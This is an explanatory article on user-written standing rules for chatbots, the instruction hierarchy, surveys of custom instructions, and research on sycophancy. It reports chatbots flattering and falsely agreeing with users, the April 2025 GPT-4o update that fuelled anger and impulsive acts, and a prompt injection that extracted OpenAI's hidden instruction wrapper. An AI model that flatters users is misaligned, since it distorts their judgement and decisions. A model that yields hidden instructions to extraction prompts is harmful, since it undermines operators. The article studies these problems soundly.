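# What user-written rules for chatbots reveal about how people want AI to behave

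## What are user-written rules, and how do they reach the chatbot?

A user-written rule is a standing instruction that a user, not the developer, gives a chatbot about how to behave. "Keep your answers to two lines" is a rule because the user expects it to apply to future answers, whereas "Answer this in two lines" applies to only one question. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have a typical answer length, a typical tone, and habits of warning or encouraging users. The developer is responsible for these defaults, but users can change many of them by writing rules.

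OpenAI added a place for such rules to ChatGPT's settings in July 2023. *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2023), which announced the feature, explained that users disliked starting every conversation afresh. In its examples, a teacher could mention just once that the class was third-grade science, a programmer could rule out Python for all future conversations, and someone shopping for a big family could have every grocery list written for six people.

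### Four kinds of rule

Custom instructions are text that a user types into a settings field and that the chatbot receives with every new conversation. Boston College's how-to guide *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* suggests lines such as "I love a good Dad joke from time to time." Rita El Khoury, a journalist at Android Authority, uses Gemini's version of the field to request three sources for further reading with each answer. El Khoury says the rule works some of the time.

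A shared prompt is a set of rules that people copy, adapt and pass on, sometimes called a protocol. The Boston College guide contains one, which its author borrowed from Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning. Howard uses the prompt to ask the model to think before it responds, to make "vv" a shortcut for a short reply, and to cut down on sentences like "as an AI model I can't".

Character cards are longer and more like fiction. A card is a structured text that defines an AI character's personality, setting, opening message and sample dialogue. For example, a card might describe a lighthouse keeper who distrusts visitors, start the conversation with a knock at the door in a storm, and include three lines of sample dialogue in the keeper's gruff voice. A card counts as a set of rules even if it contains no direct commands, because all of these details constrain how the chatbot behaves.

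Wellbeing rules are meant to protect the user from harms such as dependence, compulsive reassurance-seeking or reinforced delusions. In another invented example, someone who keeps asking about the same harmless symptom writes, "If I ask again whether it is serious, don't reassure me. Tell me I have already seen the doctor."

The four names overlap because each describes a different feature of a rule. "Custom instructions" refers to where the text is entered in the software, "shared prompt" to how it is passed on, "character card" to its format and "wellbeing rule" to its purpose. A rule against reassurance that somebody copies from a forum into ChatGPT's settings is a custom instruction, a shared prompt and a wellbeing rule, so any count of rules by kind depends on which feature the person counting uses to sort them.

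### Text ahead of the conversation

A language model writes a reply by continuing the text in front of it. That text includes the conversation up to the user's latest message, preceded by material that the user usually does not see. This material is mainly the system prompt, which the developer or operator of a product writes to set the model's behaviour. A user's rule joins this material. It does not change the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers fixed by training, so if the user deletes the rule, the next conversation starts without it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accordingly lists custom instructions among the product's features, separate from the model.

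According to OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the company also uses information from people's instructions to improve its models, for instance to teach them to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it". Users can opt out, but if they don't, their rules may have a small effect on later models.

The rule also reaches the model wrapped in other text. On the day the feature launched, the programmer Simon Willison published OpenAI's wrapper in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. Another developer, known as swyx, had extracted it by prompt injection, which here means typing messages that get a chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions. The wrapper first told the model that the user had provided the information that followed, then that this profile appeared in all of the user's conversations and was therefore "not relevant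 to 99% of requests". Before answering, the model was to "quietly think about" how closely the request was related to the profile, on a scale from directly related to not related.

So OpenAI quoted the user's words inside a paragraph of its own, which told the model to expect them to be irrelevant. This is sensible, because a teacher who asks for a pasta recipe does not want it written for third-graders. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT might overlook instructions "or apply them when not intended". The added paragraph looks like an attempt to limit the second error, at some risk of causing the first. The Boston College guide gives an example of the second error. Its writer had listed life-long learning as an interest, and ChatGPT began opening remarks with "as a life-long learner you'll appreciate".

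It is less clear how much the wrapper weakened actual rules. ChatGPT then had two boxes, one for facts about the user and one for how it should respond. The wording Willison published contains the phrase "user profile", which fits the box for facts, and Boston College describes the other box as having a much greater effect. The wording is also more than three years old, and OpenAI may well have replaced it since.

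Today ChatGPT has a single custom instructions field. OpenAI allows 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words, on the Free and Go plans, and 5,000 characters on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans. The larger limit is recent; OpenAI confirmed it on July 15, 2026, according to sfeilden's newsletter post *Custom Instructions Should Be Managed Like Mission-Critical Prompts*. OpenAI's help page gives two contradictory accounts of when an edit to the instructions takes effect: immediately in all chats, including existing ones, or only in future conversations.

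Anthropic divides user instructions among several settings. Its *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains that "Instructions for Claude" apply to every conversation on an account, project instructions apply only to chats within one project, and styles govern the tone and format of replies. Google's version began as a list of saved facts and preferences, which users can add to by asking Gemini to remember something during a conversation. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". The second states a fact, but it will act as a rule when the user asks for directions. Google now calls its personalisation features Personal Intelligence, and they include an option for users to set their own instructions.

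Users can also skip the settings and state a rule in the chat itself, but a rule given this way is more easily lost. When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT may offer to carry a summary into a new one, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the summary can leave out an earlier instruction.

### Which instruction wins

When a system prompt, a standing rule and a message are all in the same text, they can contradict one another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, addresses this with a chain of command. It ranks instructions from different sources in five levels of authority.

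| Level | Who writes the instruction | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | Root rules |
| Developer | Whoever builds a product on OpenAI's models | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the chatbot | All of the above |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Any instruction, even an implied one |

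OpenAI also writes some defaults at the developer and user levels, which developers or users can explicitly override. If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and what users think of them, places user-written rules at the bottom of the order of priority, beneath platform and developer instructions that users can neither inspect nor change. In a simple example of a conflict between these levels, a system prompt forbids copyrighted content, a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the model refuses.

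An ordinary message also overrides a custom instruction, as a system prompt does, even though the custom instruction comes earlier in the text and applies more widely. In an example from Boston College, a user's settings demand succinct answers in bullet points, but ChatGPT gives a detailed explanation when the user asks for one. This is to be expected if custom instructions rank as user instructions, because the message comes later. A custom instruction therefore applies only to what the system prompt and the current message leave open, which is still a lot, because most messages don't specify a tone, length or format.

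A custom GPT is a chatbot that a user configures for one purpose by writing its instructions, and can share with others. Neumann and colleagues count those instructions among the user-defined ones at the bottom of the hierarchy. OpenAI, however, gives people who make custom GPTs the role of developer, which would put their instructions above the messages of whoever uses the chatbot. Making a custom GPT was thus a way for an individual to give a rule more authority than a settings field provides. According to OpenAI, people with personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create custom GPTs, though existing ones still work and business and education workspaces can still make them.

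OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganising it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy of authority "fundamentally unchanged". A new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This matters for standing rules because the model now has to consider them along with preferences that the system has gathered without anyone writing them down.

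Anthropic ranks workplace instructions in a similar order. If the owner of a company account requires formal English and an employee's own instructions ask for a casual tone, Claude replies formally. But Anthropic's *Set organization instructions* says that this ranking itself relies on instructions in the prompt, and that behaviour may vary in rare cases of direct contradiction. Both rules reach the model, along with text about which to prefer, and the outcome depends on how well the model follows that text.

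### Where the defaults come from

A default is what the chatbot does when nobody has instructed it otherwise, and many rules make sense only if you know the default they respond to. Defaults come largely from training. A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text. The model can then continue a document but isn't especially likely to answer a question. Next, the developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, was intended partly as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce material for RLHF.

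A model can pick up a habit this way without anybody having chosen it. If raters slightly prefer longer answers because length looks like effort, the model will learn to write longer answers. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

A developer specification is a company's published account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude. When the first Model Spec appeared, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on RLHF, welcomed it in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* because it would help people tell intended behaviour from side effects. The Model Spec partly describes behaviour OpenAI is still aiming for, usually up to three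 months ahead of what its models do, so a user who objects to some habit of ChatGPT may be objecting to something OpenAI is also trying to remove.

A chatbot's default behavior also changes, sometimes quickly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational in January 2026 by updating the system prompt, and in March it reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". An October change made replies more concise and less flattering, but mainly for people who were not paying. The main model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notices. Two people with the same rule may therefore be correcting different default behavior, and a rule against teasers written in February 2026 may have been mostly unnecessary by April.

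### Complaint, taste or commitment

What a rule reveals about its author depends on why they wrote it. They may want to stop the chatbot from doing something that annoys them by default. They may simply have a different taste, and find the default perfectly reasonable for other people. Or they may expect to want something else later, and write the rule to try to hold themselves to what they want now.

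The instruction in the Boston College guide, "Always respond with succinct answers and bullet points", could be any of these. Three hypothetical people might have it in their settings for different reasons. Ana thinks ChatGPT pads its answers and that everyone would be better off if it stopped. Ben reads on his phone between meetings and likes lists. Carla has noticed that she asks for long explanations late at night to put off work, and she wants the chatbot to stop giving them.

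Ana, Ben and Carla have the same rule, but they would react differently if OpenAI made ChatGPT terser for everybody. Ana would feel vindicated and delete the rule, while Ben would delete it or not bother. Carla would keep it, because the chatbot would still give her two thousand words if she asked for them one night. The chatbot should drop the rule when Ana or Ben asks for a detailed explanation, but dropping it when Carla asks would defeat its purpose. She would like not to want the long answer, which is what philosophers call a second-order preference, a preference about her own preferences.

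The chain of command works well for Ana and Ben but badly for Carla, because when two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one wins. The revised Model Spec comes close to addressing her problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider what a user might regret on reflection, such as sending an angry email, but not to treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Carla's case is different because she did decide, and wrote the decision down. The model has to judge whether tonight's message is a change of mind or the lapse she was guarding against.

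The wording of a rule sometimes shows why the user wrote it. The full sentence in the guide continues "rather than unnecessary filler words and drawn-out explanations", which names a fault, so the rule is more likely to be a complaint. A rule that ends "even if I ask you to" is almost certainly a commitment. Many rules have no such clue, and then readers can't tell from the text alone whether the rule reflects a fault in the product, a personal preference or the user's worry about themselves.

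## What do people put in their custom instructions?

Custom instructions are private, so researchers outside the AI companies mostly have to rely on the ones people choose to post. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, gathered 128 of them from Reddit. They searched two years of posts in communities about ChatGPT, OpenAI and Anthropic, kept direct replies of more than 100 characters, and used a language model to pick out those containing actual instructions. The most common approach was to forbid something the chatbot does by default, as in "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level" or "do not use emojis or forced casual phrases". Other users told the model to act as an expert, or invented settings for it, such as V=1 for brief replies and V=3 for in-depth discussion.

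The study was about how people get knowledge from chatbots. A second model checked each example against ten problems in that area, such as flattery, hedging and unreliable citations, and two human experts validated its labels. By this measure, 92.1% of the instructions addressed at least one problem, which is probably an overestimate. Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) reused the collection in *Offscript*. They counted 115 examples and kept only the 65 that dealt with how to find or present information. Most of the other 50 asked for role-play ("speak in the style of Donald Trump") or tried to get round the model's safety measures. The two results are consistent only if the ten problems are very broad, and some are. One is the need for skill in writing prompts, which almost any ready-made prompt reduces.

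### Eleven prompts from LessWrong

Neither paper reports how often people ask for particular things, such as short answers. A thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, allows a rough count. In the opening post, *Do you even have a system prompt?*, Croissanthology (2025) complained that hardly anyone had a good system prompt. The thread uses the term for any standing rules, including custom instructions. Readers replied with their own rules and a few by other people.

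Eleven of the prompts are longer than one line and complete enough to sort.

| Type of rule | Prompts that contain it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Correct me or disagree with me | 9 |
| Mark what is uncertain | 7 |
| Ask clarifying questions, at least when a request is vague | 6 |
| Facts about the user | 6 |
| Keep answers short | 5 |
| No stock openings or closings | 3 |
| Banned words, phrasings or punctuation | 3 |
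| No disclaimers, moralising or referrals to professionals | 3 |
| Typed shortcuts that change the chatbot's behaviour | 2 |

This tally was compiled for this reference. Each prompt counts once under each type, however many rules of that type it contains, and several versions of a prompt by the same author count as one. The tally excludes one-liners like "All code goes inside triple backtick" and a prompt that a commenter quoted only to report that it hadn't worked. The counts are minimums because authors redacted some passages and the archived copy of the thread cuts off long prompts.

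These users are unusual. Abram Demski, whose prompt is for a project in decision theory, is an AI safety researcher, and Ozzie Gooen runs an institute for quantifying uncertainty. Another contributor's prompt includes 24,000 words of notes that Claude wrote for future conversations. LessWrong also prizes argument, so it is unsurprising that its members ask to be contradicted. The thread is good evidence of the kinds of rule people write, but weak evidence of how common each kind is among ChatGPT's users. Even on LessWrong, most people may have had no rules, if the complaint that started the thread was right.

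### What each kind of rule is for

Some users ask for correction because chatbots can accept a mistaken premise or praise a weak idea. One prompt in the thread reads, "Push back if I'm likely wrong; say what I'm missing", and another includes the words "agreement must be earned through reason". Five of the nine prompts of this type mention flattery or sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy. Experiments have also found this tendency. Instead of flattery, Demski's prompt asks the model to address any problems with an idea and, if the idea is sound, to develop it further.

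Users who write rules about uncertainty mostly want the chatbot to flag the specific claims it is unsure of, not to be more cautious overall. If a chatbot states guesses in the same tone as facts, or attaches the same warning to everything, the reader can't tell which sentences to check. One user tells Claude to stop writing disclaimers about being a language model and to put "[may need verification]" after claims it is unsure of. Gooen wants labels such as "High confidence:" and "Speculative:". A user in Belgium wants percentages, though not for obvious statements. A New Zealander's prompt covers both errors: "Don't hedge unless uncertainty is real. Don't fake confidence."

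The authors disagree more about clarifying questions. Without them, a chatbot may guess what an ambiguous request means and answer the wrong question at length. The New Zealander wants it to ask "instead of guessing". The author with the 24,000 words of notes is happy to get several questions in one message, ideally with an explanation of what different answers would imply. But the Belgian user allows a question only if the request is too vague and the answer would clearly improve the reply, and a writer called Yuxi forbids the chatbot to end any reply with a question. A single default probably couldn't suit all four.

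Users ask for brevity in only five of the eleven prompts, though some of them set exact limits. One sets a limit of 500 words, or 100 for definitions and translations, with an exception for drafts and deep research. The Belgian user wants fewer than 50 words in casual conversation and a 70% cut in verbosity for complex work. Most of these rules are meant to cut padding, but one user gives a personal reason, "my reading speed is not that fast", which isn't evidence that anything is wrong with the default. Gooen wants long responses with clear headings for skimming.

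A related group of rules targets text that delays the answer or keeps the conversation going after it. Yuxi tells the chatbot, "Do not begin with a recap. Begin immediately with the content", and forbids it from ending with requests for permission. The Belgian user gives "That's an interesting question! Let me break this down for you..." as a reply to avoid and "X because Y" as the model to follow. Gooen again differs, asking for three to six follow-up points after every substantial reply.

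Some bans on words and punctuation have a practical purpose, even though they look like the pettiest rules. The Belgian user forbids em dashes several times, in capital letters, and also bans "ensure", "delve" and proverbs. This user has nothing against em dashes, and the reason for the rule is "simply that I never use them myself". That makes sense for someone who uses Claude to help with emails and other writing, where a dash would look out of place. Yuxi bans "riff on" and "winks at" as journalists' phrases and requires the same word for the same meaning throughout, which helps in technical writing. The New Zealander bans sentences of the form "not x but y". All of these rules respond to a recognisable chatbot style, which readers notice more as they read more of it.

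People include facts about themselves to avoid answers that would suit somebody else. OpenAI had this use in mind from the start, and its examples included the third-grade teacher and the programmer who avoids Python. In the Reddit collection, a user who is "not american" angrily forbids Fahrenheit, miles, pounds, yards and inches. Gooen lists an age, a time zone, a repetitive strain injury and a keyboard layout. The Belgian user's to-do list, which Claude could read, stored dates in universal time, so a task for May 26 appeared as 10 p.m. on May 25. The prompt explains the time difference at length, but the user reports that Claude still struggles with due dates. Another user describes a career, a marriage and a family at some length, hoping the model will infer most preferences.

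The two prompts with shortcuts are more like software. In Gooen's, a plus sign means "expand this point" and "counter" asks for counterarguments. In the Belgian prompt, "thnk" tells Claude to reason at much greater length before it answers, and "ghghgh" tells it that its last reply ignored the rules and that it should reread them and try again. Its writer evidently expected Claude to ignore the rules often enough to justify a shortcut. Several commenters in the thread doubted that such prompts improve anything beyond tone and format.

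Some users write rules to counter the developer's hidden instructions rather than a habit of the model. One tells Claude that, "contrary to the generic system instructions you have received", several questions at once are welcome. The Belgian user asks Claude to disregard an instruction to behave as if it cannot recognise faces. A third prompt, written about two years after Willison published the wrapper in July 2023, ends by insisting that all of it always applies, in answer to the wrapper's line about "99% of requests".

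### From apologies to flattery

In 2023 people complained about different things. *ChatGPT* (0xf2, 2023), a list of rules on the code-sharing site GitHub, begins with "NEVER mention that you're an AI." It also forbids "sorry", "apologies" and "regret", even in sentences that express no remorse. It tells ChatGPT to answer "I don't know", without explaining why, when a question concerns events after September 2021, where the model's knowledge ended. A guide by Spyscape, written when custom instructions were new, describes the behavior these rules were meant to stop: a disclaimer beginning "As an AI language model…" and a reminder of the September 2021 cutoff that kept returning however often the user told ChatGPT they already knew.

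It is hard to say how many people felt this strongly, because they copied from one another. *joenandez chatgpt custom instructions* (ciphertxt, 2023), a copy of another GitHub user's rules, opens with the same two rules, almost word for word. The sentence about remorse, apology and regret also appears in Clark and colleagues' Reddit collection. All three appearances may come from one author, although the people who copied the sentence presumably agreed with it. Another prompt from the period, which a commenter on Hacker Q&A admits to having "stolen off the internet", tells the model that its users are experts in AI and ethics and don't need reminders about either.

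By 2025 the LessWrong users were mainly asking for less agreement. None of their eleven prompts forbids apologies, but Yuxi's forbids thanking the user for pointing out a mistake. The model should "Simply say 'noted'" and fix the error. Chatbots had apparently begun to thank users for corrections where they used to apologize. Clark and colleagues found that none of their 128 instructions used the word "sycophancy", though many were meant to prevent it, for instance by asking for "interesting opinions (that don't have to be the same as mine)". Three of the eleven LessWrong prompts use the word or a form of it.

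The evidence for 2026 comes from OpenAI, which changed ChatGPT to reduce teasers in March and flattery in October. These changes suggest that users were still complaining about both, but they do not show what users were writing in their custom instructions by then.

The prompts from the two years come from different groups of people, which weakens the comparison. Programmers on GitHub in 2023 and LessWrong members in 2025 might have disagreed about chatbots in any year, and LessWrong members were likely to know the word sycophancy before most people did. Three of the eleven prompts also still make the older complaints about disclaimers, moralising or advice to see a professional. Still, a change in the chatbots' default behaviour is the simplest explanation for at least part of the difference. A rule about a September 2021 knowledge cutoff has no purpose once a model has been trained on later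 events. When one LessWrong member posted a prompt assembled from older advice, Croissanthology asked whether "do not hallucinate" was still relevant and compared the experience to reading "legacy text of a bygone era". People seldom have a reason to reopen a settings field, so a rule found there may have been written for a chatbot that has since changed.

### Preferences in ordinary prompts

Custom instructions contain only the preferences that people wrote down as standing rules. People express others in everyday messages, and Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to classify those in *Promptile*. They collected 1,445 past prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and discarded 309 as too short or lacking content. Starting from categories in earlier work, two researchers independently marked the parts of each prompt that expressed a preference, then settled their disagreements through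 discussion. They then interviewed each of the nine users for 15 minutes about what their prompts had meant.

The resulting taxonomy has four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Field, topic, earlier conversation, kind of input | "This is a part of an HCI academic paper." |
| Instruction | Task, role, scenario, steps to follow, how the model should deal with the user | "When your opinion differs from mine, you need to persuade me." |
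| Supporting information | Examples, background, outside theories or sources | "What I am currently doing is..." |
| Output | Format, length, style and tone | "No more than fifty words." |

Context helps identify when a preference applies, and the other three dimensions cover what a user might want to reuse. Most of the LessWrong rules fit the scheme easily. Brevity and banned words belong under output, and facts about the user mostly under supporting information. Requests for correction fall under instruction, in a category for how the model should interact with the user rather than what its answer should contain. Wan and colleagues studied only nine people and don't report how often each category occurred, so their data can't show whether requests for correction are as prominent in ordinary prompts as on LessWrong.

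The interviews are more informative than the categories. One participant first asked for a narrative presentation that an unfamiliar audience could follow, later shortened this to "storytelling expression for academic settings", and used the shorter version from then on. Another said a prompt that performs poorly isn't worth saving, even if it describes exactly what they want. If users in general behave like this, the rules in their settings are the ones that seemed to work. Users would tend not to keep a request that the chatbot repeatedly failed to follow, so a survey of custom instructions would miss it.

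Preferences also depend on the task. The researchers built a tool that suggests fragments of people's own old prompts for use in a new one. Sixteen students tried it while reading academic papers, and 15 changed at least one suggestion. "Some don't really fit", one explained. Custom instructions apply to every conversation, and users can't choose which ones to include each time, which may be why the longer LessWrong prompts contain so many exceptions.

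### Rules for coding agents

Programmers also write standing rules for AI coding assistants, in files stored with a project's code. Many of these files are public, so researchers have been able to study them more systematically. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) examined 401 projects with rules for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, classifying 30 by hand and the rest with a language model. Facts about the project, its coding conventions, and general good practice each appeared in 84% to 89% of the projects. Only half told the model how to behave or respond, and those instructions made up 8% of all lines. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 files in an older Cursor format, but coded only 65 rule files by hand. Code quality and engineering practice accounted for 30.4% of the coded passages, and the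 assistant's own behaviour for either 8.2% or 14.1% (the paper gives both figures). *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used the broadest sample, 3,387 files for four kinds of coding tool. On average across the four formats, 81% of files had lists of dos and don'ts, 71% had commands for building and running the software, and 71% described how the project is organised. A typical line, "Cache expensive operations", would also be sound advice for a new human colleague. The contrast with chat is clearest for length and detail, which 12% of the projects in Jiang and Nam's sample mention, whereas five of the eleven LessWrong prompts ask for short answers. None of the three studies reports a category for flattery.

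## Why do so many rules forbid flattery?

Chatbots flatter people, and the best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, which describe the training that probably produced the flattery and the test users who had liked the update.

### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act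 on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several scores for each answer, called reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April version added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

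Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test. The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

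A group of users approved of a model that OpenAI soon withdrew for flattering people too much. They may have been unlike the users who objected, or anyone may enjoy a few such replies and tire of them after a weekend.

OpenAI also reminded users that they could change ChatGPT's behaviour with custom instructions. Many people were already doing so, some with Absolute Mode, a shared prompt that removes all warmth from the chatbot's replies.

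### What Reddit users noticed and wrote

Complaints continued long after OpenAI withdrew the update. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members, for 73 words and phrases they associated with sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025. They paraphrased every quotation to protect users' privacy.

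Some users recognise flattery by its phrasing. One was tired of hearing that a programming question was "precisely the type" that distinguishes real understanding, and wanted ChatGPT to "Just answer the damn question directly." Others test for flattery, like the startup founder who proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported every one. Some pretend to be somebody else, put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or reword a question to see whether the chatbot's position changes. Rewording the question is a good test, because an answer that changes with the user's apparent wishes isn't based on the facts. Memories of older versions are less reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates.

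These users put some thought into wording their rules. The founder uses custom instructions to tell ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and to correct factual errors gently. Another user thinks prohibitions backfire because "don't do X" draws the model's attention to X, and recommends giving it a list of acceptable opening phrases instead. A third changed "You are" to "Be" throughout and reported that ChatGPT began to sound like Alexa. A fourth set up an "initiative" mode for follow-up questions and reports that, outside that mode, the chatbot answers a question like what 1+1 is with just "2". All of these accounts are reports from satisfied users rather than tests. Some people skip rules and try to hide what they want to hear, for example by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning that they felt ill after eating one.

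A second paper, *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), gives more examples but isn't independent evidence, because it analyses the same 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments. One user adjusted a prompt for several weeks until the flattery fell "to a tolerable level". When another told ChatGPT about a quarrel with a colleague, it replied that the user's feelings were "completely justified" and that raising the matter was brave. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, and that the advice would have escalated a mostly imaginary conflict.

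Noshin and colleagues estimate that 7.97% of the discussion was about custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy, that 9.46% expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and that 9.96% expressed positive ones. They counted words from lists to get these figures, and they warn that the results are approximate. The search terms were broad enough to include "letter", "press", "conversation" and "somewhat", so a post about a cover letter could have entered the collection along with all its comments. To measure feelings, the researchers used a lexicon that labels individual words as positive or negative, which makes it hard to distinguish "I love the encouragement" from "I'd love it to stop encouraging me".

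The half-point difference between positive and negative feelings is therefore meaningless. The first figure also doesn't show that 8% of ChatGPT users write rules against flattery, because the researchers searched for discussions of sycophancy. The study does show that many people on r/ChatGPT dislike the flattery, that many others value it, and that some of those who dislike it write rules to stop it.

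### Users who want the warmth

The users who defended ChatGPT's manner often had serious reasons. One, who works in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it had taken courage to seek support. Another compared its replies to "Unconditional Positive Regard", the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. In one of Noshin and Sultana's examples, a neurodivergent user with a history of depression and panic attacks had started calling ChatGPT "mom". After an update changed its replies, the user wrote that the compliments were "all gone".

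Many people felt a similar loss in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company soon gave the older model back to paying subscribers. The protests show strong attachment to GPT-4o, but people missed its familiar voice or a writing style they had learned to work with, as well as its flattery.

Kindness is also different from false agreement. "It took courage to seek support" acknowledges an effort without endorsing a claim that might be wrong. A user could want replies like that and still want to be told that a business plan has a flaw. Unfortunately, most experiments on flattery change kindness and false agreement at the same time.

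### What people prefer when they try both

Critics of sycophancy most often cite the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both studies, people who got the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. But in the live conversations, the researchers had instructed the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable",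 so participants may have been rejecting condemnation as much as choosing flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots and then pick one to continue with. One chatbot affirmed their views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. The affirming chatbot was picked by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenger were more likely to mention objective advice. In another of the team's studies, participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with the affirming one ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51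 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), an effect that someone choosing a chatbot after a short chat could not foresee.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a chatbot a prompt that resembles users' rules against flattery. They told it to judge claims on their merits, point out bad reasoning and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Two hundred people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with this "objective" assistant, the same model without special instructions, or one of two more flattering versions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. The objective assistant ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Yet the people in the discussions rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5,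 against 4.41 for the default, and found it less respectful. The prompts changed tone as well as agreement, so the lower ratings may be a reaction to bluntness. These people also hadn't asked for such an assistant, and someone who had written the prompt might see disagreement as what they asked for.

Adding flattery to the default didn't raise the ratings in that study, and in a larger one it lowered them slightly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions, for instance about investing or giving money away, with a chatbot available for some of the decisions. People rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. These results are evidence against the idea that users always want more flattery. But about 62%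 of the considerations the default version raised already supported whatever the person was leaning towards, and the experiment didn't include a version that agreed less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. They also tested 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations.

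Many people don't notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning models with two chatbots, one that confirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They achieved about 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and about 5% with the other. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 didn't describe any difference related to sycophancy. In interviews, one participant said "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude", while two others found that a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people called the flattering and non-flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

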